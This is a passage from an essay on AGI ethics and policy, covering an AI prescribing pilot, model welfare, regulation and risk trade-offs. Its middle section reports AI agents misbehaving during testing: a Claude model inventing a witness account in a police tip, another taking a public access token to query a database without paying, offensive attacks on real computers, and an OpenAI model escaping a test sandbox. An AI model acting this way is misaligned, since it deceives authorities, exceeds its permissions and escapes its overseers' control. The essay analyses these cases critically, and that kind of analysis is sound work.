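$$0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$$

so after the first stage they could be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients the limit falls to about 0.6%. That seems good enough when the likely error is a cream that irritates the skin. It would be much too high for errors that do permanent damage, because in a service with 50,000 patients, 0.6% is 300 people. The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every error, that later patients resemble the first 500, and that the AI stays the same. If Nolla replaced the model with a newer one, most of the evidence would concern a system that no longer treats anyone.

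A similar scheme had already caused argument in Utah. An AI from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions there for $4 each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of later ones, chosen at random. This sampling can reveal a common fault, but it does little to protect an individual patient. If ten people received dangerous renewals, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the sample missed all ten.

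In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic programme immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who kept refilling prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) said that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in staged pilots like this.

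Nolla's pilot is safer than Doctronic's in one respect, because acne creams are less dangerous than many drugs for chronic illness. But it is riskier in another, because a first prescription depends on a diagnosis, while a renewal continues a treatment that a doctor once chose. A visit to a doctor can also reveal problems the patient didn't come about. For example, a teenager who asks for acne treatment may mention that he has stopped going to school.

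Deflationary and substantialist critics could agree on most of the safeguards: a short list of drugs, a company that has to pay for harm, a doctor who looks at real cases, and an end date. They would disagree about what justifies relaxing supervision. Someone who thinks performance is evidence of intelligence, as Chen and colleagues do, can compare the three stages to the training of a junior doctor, who also earns independence by doing well under supervision. If the AI eventually makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, requiring a doctor's signature on every prescription may add only cost and delay. Dignum could reply that the doctor is there to take responsibility as well as to catch mistakes, so she would still be needed however few mistakes the AI made.

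For acne, the substantialist has the stronger argument, provided that Nolla does bear the liability and can afford it. But 500 correct choices of cream are no evidence that an AI would notice when a patient is frightened or confused, as a junior doctor usually would.

They would also disagree about whether to judge the pilot as a precedent. A deflationary critic can assess it simply as an acne service. Someone who expects much more capable systems soon will also ask what happens when companies request a longer list of drugs each year and every extension looks small. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here, because even a much more capable model at Nolla could still only choose from the list. Nolla's contract limits the exemption to the services in its proposal, and every party must sign any amendment to the proposal. As long as those limits hold, whether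 the model is AGI hardly matters to the ethics of this deployment.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Nobody had drawn up such a list for the Claude model that sent a false murder tip to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On the night of 18 July 2026, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank,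 then submitted the form.

The police system marked the email as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

One way to describe this is that Anthropic tested a tool carelessly. "Misused" would be a little strong, because nobody meant any harm. Anthropic let Claude use the live web and told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit "anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms. Claude arguably did as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The blank fields support this, since someone who wanted to deceive the police would be unlikely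 to ask for a call and leave no number. In other work, Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, and the false tip doesn't clearly meet either part of that definition.

This description doesn't explain what the police received. No person chose the site, invented the witness or submitted the form, so explaining why those words arrived requires saying what the system was trying to do. It treated the form as part of its task and supplied what a witness might write. List argues that we should recognise agents by this kind of explanation. In his account, a system has free will, in a practical sense, if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as acting on goals and beliefs, having more than one option, and controlling which option it takes. He doesn't try to settle whether any current AI qualifies. There is at least a modest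 case that Claude Haiku 4.5 does, since it could have left the form unsent.

Better instructions would not have fully solved the problem either. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted them because it expected a confirmation page to follow. Toolmakers don't usually have to consider that kind of error, which depends on what the tool expects.

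Anthropic's general explanation fits the false tip poorly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among four kinds of unintended action and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. But nothing had blocked Claude on the police site. Persistence much better describes another case in the report, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. "Agent misbehaving" is a reasonable description of that case, and an even more reasonable one of an earlier incident in which the same model attacked real computers during a security exercise. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Anthropic found that the model still took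 offensive actions, even as it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

We can best explain the tip by treating Claude as an agent that made a bad mistake, but this doesn't move the blame from Anthropic to Claude. Acting on goals may be necessary for moral responsibility, but it isn't enough. If a teacher told a class of eight-year-olds to practise filling in forms on real websites and one of them reported a murder, the teacher would deserve most of the blame. Claude also can't pay damages, and retraining it is more like a repair than a punishment.

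Coeckelbergh's two traditional conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, fit Anthropic well. The company controlled whether the model had live internet access. Nobody there could have predicted this particular tip, but anyone who tells a model to carry out tasks on random webpages should expect it to fill in forms, some of them important. The nine-day delay between finding the tip and telling the police was entirely due to people, not the model. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review, but according to the police it had shut down the testing process on the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to call them then.

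The law is less clear than the ethics. A crime of false reporting generally requires someone who knows the report is false, and no person at Anthropic knew there was a report. A civil claim generally requires harm, and a message in a spam folder did very little harm. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. A court may answer that question in the lawsuit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents, which caused more damage.

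Describing an AI system as a misbehaving agent can make a company sound like a bystander, while describing it as a misused tool can suggest that a careful user would have had nothing to fear. Each description also suggests a remedy, and Anthropic adopted both. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which restricts the system as one would a dangerous tool, and it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. It concedes that training alone isn't yet enough. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, made a similar point about earlier incidents in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, saying that the task is increasingly to decide what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

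### Whether people can wrong a machine

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog itself and not only its owner. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban applies only to extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but it takes the possibility seriously. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included a welfare assessment of the model, and the company later let some of its models end certain conversations.

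Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

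Whether an AI system has moral status does not depend on whether AGI exists. A mouse can't write a contract or prove a theorem, but most people think it is wrong to torture one because it can feel pain. A system far short of AGI could therefore have moral status, while a machine that did every job in an office might have none, which is consistent with Searle's argument. Suleyman treats capability and experience as separate questions, since he expects a great deal from AI but denies that it has any experience. Hanssen and Nichele suggested that weak AI calls for different moral rights and obligations because it lacks a body, but having a body isn't enough to create obligations, since we owe none to a robot vacuum cleaner.

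People link the two questions partly because models use language fluently. A model that describes its distress convincingly seems more likely to be in distress than one that plays chess. But the model learned from what millions of people wrote about their own distress, so its descriptions are weak evidence that it feels any. Mitchell's warning about reading human qualities into programs applies here. Talking to models is a poor way to find out whether they feel anything, though this doesn't show that they feel nothing.

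Anthropic's ban barely inconveniences users, so even a small chance that the models can suffer might justify it. There is also a case for the ban that doesn't depend on the models' moral status. Kant thought that people shouldn't be cruel to animals because it hardens them towards other people. Someone who spends hours tormenting a humanlike chatbot may be forming a similar habit, though that would need evidence.

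Suleyman's two claims are independent. If models do suffer, their suffering would matter even though saying so makes them harder to control. That difficulty would be a reason to be careful about what developers train models to believe, and perhaps a reason not to build them. His worry about control is still serious, and it exposes a conflict within the substantialist list. Good oversight requires people to be free to correct a model, retrain it and switch it off. If those acts might wrong the model, the duty to oversee it conflicts with the duty not to harm it. Unlike a right not to be retrained, a ban on gratuitous cruelty avoids this conflict, because nobody needs to torment a model to supervise it.

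The Pope's warning and Dignum's insistence that an artefact can't be a responsible agent are both about shifting blame. If Claude were a legal person, Anthropic could have told the Philadelphia police that Claude was responsible. But the law can grant protection from cruelty and legal personhood separately. Laws against cruelty protect dogs without making them liable for their bites, and companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they feel pain. A legislature could forbid cruelty to AI models and still hold their makers responsible for everything the models do.

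## Setting priorities and rules while the question is open

Legislators and funders have to decide what to forbid and what to pay for long before anyone settles whether AGI is near. Each side accuses the other of making those decisions worse. Many deflationary authors say talk of AGI distracts people from the damage AI already does, while many substantialists say dismissing AGI will leave society unprepared for it.

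### The charge of distraction

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright infringement and political deepfakes. Ball, a science writer, cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says warnings of extinction may create a convenient smokescreen for the real dangers, intentionally or not. Ball doesn't think the people who give these warnings are lying, but he thinks apocalyptic stories about AI misplace blame. When an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue". According to Melanie Mitchell, OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

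The charge can be about what the public worries about or what institutions do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the institutional version: money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes can't go to people whom AI is harming now, many of them already marginalised. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) gave similar advice to leaders considering a new international AI agency, and warned them against shutting important voices out of the debate too early. Nature's 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

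Promises of AGI may distract as much as warnings do. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the race to AGI seems to have its own momentum, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. It recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars hoping for general advances in AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. Tech Policy Press's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* similarly warns policymakers against basing their goals on what technology companies say they can deliver.

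*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in these claims. Investment in AI and fear of extinction rose together, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Companies also worry a good deal about immediate harms, because those harms damage their brands. The paper accepts that abstract talk about future systems could distract people, especially if the speaker plays down present harms.

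### What an experiment found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

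If existential warnings distract people, the group that read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The differences were:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
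| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of hypotheses, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 are statistically significant. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

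Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction charge, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

A survey experiment can't show much about how money or legislators' time is allocated. Participants could give every risk a high score, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between deepfakes and superintelligence. Its members might spend four on superintelligence without becoming less worried about deepfakes. The experiment also measured the effect of five headlines in one sitting, on people who had probably seen many like them already. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the result counts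 against a simple account of how individuals respond but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Someone could test the institutional version by counting grants, hearings and laws over several years. But ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once, so a rise in spending on present harms wouldn't rule out distraction, because spending might have risen further without the talk of extinction.

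Experts' concerns about AI are spread across several risks, and they haven't settled on catastrophe as the main one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, centralised power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the choices were random. Most of the leading risks are harms that have already begun and could get much worse.

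Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns warning of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation either, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Priorities compete most in countries with the least money. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, suggests that governments there may be rational to treat AI safety as a luxury, since many of their citizens lack electricity. It also says that the most important risks for these countries, such as disinformation and misuse of surveillance, are already present. In this case, safety loses out mainly to enthusiasm for adopting AI, along with pressure from abroad, rather than to fear of superintelligence.

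The evidence is therefore against the charge of distraction where public concern is at issue, and the charge remains unproven for institutions. It is most convincing when someone uses the promise of AGI to excuse a present harm, as Eric Schmidt did with AI's emissions. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings distract people, so their results don't apply to such promises.

### The charge of complacency

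In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature* that people can worry about two things at once. This is true, as the experiment later suggested, but it doesn't address a complaint about fixed budgets. Their better argument is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price and Connelly use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its boosters. Engineers had argued for hours the night before that it was too dangerous to launch, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part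 that failed, and nobody has quite that relationship to AGI. They object that *Nature* dismissed the warnings without evidence strong enough to justify ignoring a risk to everyone alive.

Williams (2026), a philosopher sceptical about imminent superintelligence, makes a similar concession in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He knows of no decisive argument against it, so he thinks the chance that sceptics are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

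Some policymakers have been complacent about AGI. TIME reported that those in Washington had mostly dismissed it as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. Deflationary arguments may not have caused this, since politicians neglect many distant risks even when scholars don't play them down. The charge of encouraging complacency also doesn't fit deflationary authors such as Dignum, who accepts prohibitions in particular domains, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who want an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities. It fits Hanna and Bender better, because anyone who believes that AGI is a myth has little reason to prepare for it.

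Warnings can backfire as well. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who said AGI was close, hoping to slow it down, only sped it up. *Nature* had made the related point that governments may race to build a machine they hear is all-powerful. Both claims are plausible, but they have the same problem as the distraction charge. ChatGPT's commercial success would have started a race anyway, and nobody knows how much the warnings added.

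### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Several scholars tried to end this quarrel before ChatGPT existed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side had selfish reasons to read the other's work. Rules and collaborations set up now will shape how people handle more powerful systems, and people working on present problems can use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

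A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble, because they ran together four separate choices:

- whether to study present systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones
- how much uncertainty to accept
- how far to concentrate on extreme harms

Each is a matter of degree. A researcher who asks whether today's credit-scoring programs will entrench inequality for generations is studying present systems and distant effects, so the old labels don't fit her work. The labels also led people to rebut claims their opponents hadn't made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat because a survey showed that experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom, whom he was criticizing, had never claimed that it would come soon.

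Clearer labels don't remove real disagreements about values or the pace of progress. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed working around these disagreements with an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who can't agree on principles agree on a measure, each for their own reasons. Much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. Stix and Maas suggested four areas where it might work for AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and systems that covertly steer what people see and do. For example, one person might support rules on covert steering because they object to manipulative advertising, and another because they fear a regime could use AI to fix its values in place permanently.

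They also drew on two historical examples. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975, agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and helped shape the public debate. Nanotechnologists quarrelled in public in 2003, which left an oversimplified picture of their field.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement that leaves out the parties' reasons may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody knows under what conditions each party supported it. It may also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development" and carry on as before. The remedy is to agree on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

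Bridging has largely failed to bring researchers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps. The separation may be less complete than this sounds. They sorted papers by keywords, and about half the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. But only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both, and the network split further when Roytburg and Miller removed its best-connected authors.

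People don't have to write papers together to support the same law, though, and that was all Stix and Maas asked for.

### Laws that do without the word

Legislators have regulated advanced AI without deciding what AGI is. The European Union's AI Act regulates some systems according to their use and others according to the type of model. The rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depend on the developer and on how much computation went into training the model.

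| Law | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on uses | A high-risk use, such as choosing job applicants or scoring credit | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight |
| EU AI Act, on models | A general-purpose model; extra duties if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Document the model; for the largest, also assess risks and report serious incidents |
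| California SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's rules on AI models already apply, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

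An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the American one in just under four months. A regulator can check a count of operations from a company's records, which is a great advantage over a criterion like "most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft eventually replaced AGI in their contract with calendar dates for much the same reason.

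The EU AI Act comes closest to the concept of general intelligence when it defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Chen and colleagues would call that a fair start on a definition. But the Act's definition doesn't depend on whether the model matches a person, so Dignum could apply it without changing her views.

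Training computation is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in just over two years, and the American laws would no longer cover a new model with the same ability. A count of training operations also leaves out improvements made after training. A different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any more training. The EU Act partly allows for these problems, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that a model above it does not.

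Rules about uses and rules about developers also cover different problems. A rule about medical uses would cover Nolla's acne service however small the model. Rules about uses would hardly apply to the Claude model that sent a false murder tip, because nobody had deployed it for police work. A rule about developers at least applies to the company whatever its model does, although the tip did far too little harm to count as a critical incident in California.

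SB 53 shows that people can agree on a law without sharing the same reasons for it. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The possible causes include a model helping someone make weapons, which worries people who regard AI as a tool, and a model evading its developer's control, which worries people who regard it as an agent.

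### Resilience or limits

Narayanan and Kapoor, too, favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their general policy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. They also want more technical experts in government and better tools for finding software flaws before criminals do. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) explicitly set AGI aside, though they advise everyone to assume that progress will continue or speed up. Their recommendations are similar and include randomised trials before AI is widely deployed in high-stakes fields, and monitoring afterwards.

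The alternative is to limit development itself. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did so, but Roytburg and Miller count the letter's broad support as common ground between the two camps. Other proposals would restrict who may train or possess the most capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such restrictions are hard to enforce, because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. They argue that restrictions also concentrate power in the few companies still allowed to build the models, and leave everyone else unprepared if a dangerous model gets out anyway. These are serious objections to a permanent ban on wide access, but they have less force against a temporary limit on the few developers at the frontier, whose data centres are too big to hide.

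The case for limits is that resilience works only if society survives the first failures and has time to learn from them. A bank can recover from a break-in and fix its software, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. And if each generation of AI builds the next within months, a more capable system may cause another failure while institutions are still studying the last one. The choice between limits and resilience therefore depends more on how much AI is now speeding up its own development than on whether people call the result AGI.

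Resilience is the better default because it also helps if progress turns out to be slow. Limits are easier to justify when they apply to particular capabilities, and governments could decide in advance what evidence would trigger them. Waiting until a laboratory announces AGI would be a poor plan, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give.

### A safeguard that costs a million

Suppose a region's hospitals could spend $1 million on a backup system that lets them treat patients when their computers fail. The disaster they fear is an attack by highly capable AI agents that shuts them all for weeks and costs $1 billion. Assume that it will happen if the substantialist forecast is right, unless something prevents it, and can't happen otherwise. The backup would cut the chance of the shutdown by a tenth. If *p* is the probability that the forecast is right, the backup pays for itself when, in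 millions of dollars,

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 \times p > 1$$

or when *p* is above 1%.

The backup would also help in ordinary power cuts and ransomware attacks. If it prevents $0.8 million of such losses, the forecast has to justify only the remaining $0.2 million of its cost, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. A sceptic who puts *p* at 0.5% would have rejected the backup on the first calculation but should now accept it. She can vote for the same budget as someone who puts *p* at 50%, which is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind.

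They would still disagree about expensive measures, such as a limit on development that halves the chance of the shutdown but costs the region $50 million in delayed medical tools and other lost benefits. This limit is worth the money only if *p* is above 10%, so the sceptic would vote against it.

The calculation depends on several guesses besides *p*. If the forecast is right but the attack still has only a one-in-five chance of happening, the thresholds for the backup rise to 5% and 1%. If instead the backup cuts the chance by a hundredth rather than a tenth, they rise to 10% and 2%. Hassabis's 50% chance of AGI by 2030 can't simply be used as *p*, because AGI could arrive without anyone attacking a hospital.

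The sum also ignores what else the hospitals could do with the money. Suppose another $1 million project, such as hiring nurses, would prevent $3 million of harm this year. The backup is then the better choice only if

$$100p + 0.8 > 3$$

which means that *p* must be above 2.2%. This is the distraction argument in its most reasonable form. It doesn't require anyone to think that AGI is a myth, only that the hospitals can't afford both.

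A total in dollars also does not show who bears the losses. Patients in the poorest district may gain most from the nurses and least from the backup, and Dignum would ask whether anyone had consulted them.

Extreme losses cause a different problem. Under Price and Connelly's rule, raising the possible loss from $1 billion to $1 trillion would lower the threshold for justifying the backup without its everyday benefits from 1% to 0.001%. But nobody can tell a probability of 0.001% from one ten times smaller, and anyone can justify nearly any expense by imagining a bigger disaster. Human extinction has no sensible price. Before multiplying probability by loss in such cases, people have to judge whether the danger is credible and whether the measure might create dangers of its own.

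Finally, the calculation assumes the hospitals decide only once. They could instead wait a year for better evidence about *p*, which would be sensible if they could install the backup in a week. But if the backup takes two years to build and the laboratory leaders are right about their dates, the evidence may arrive too late to use.
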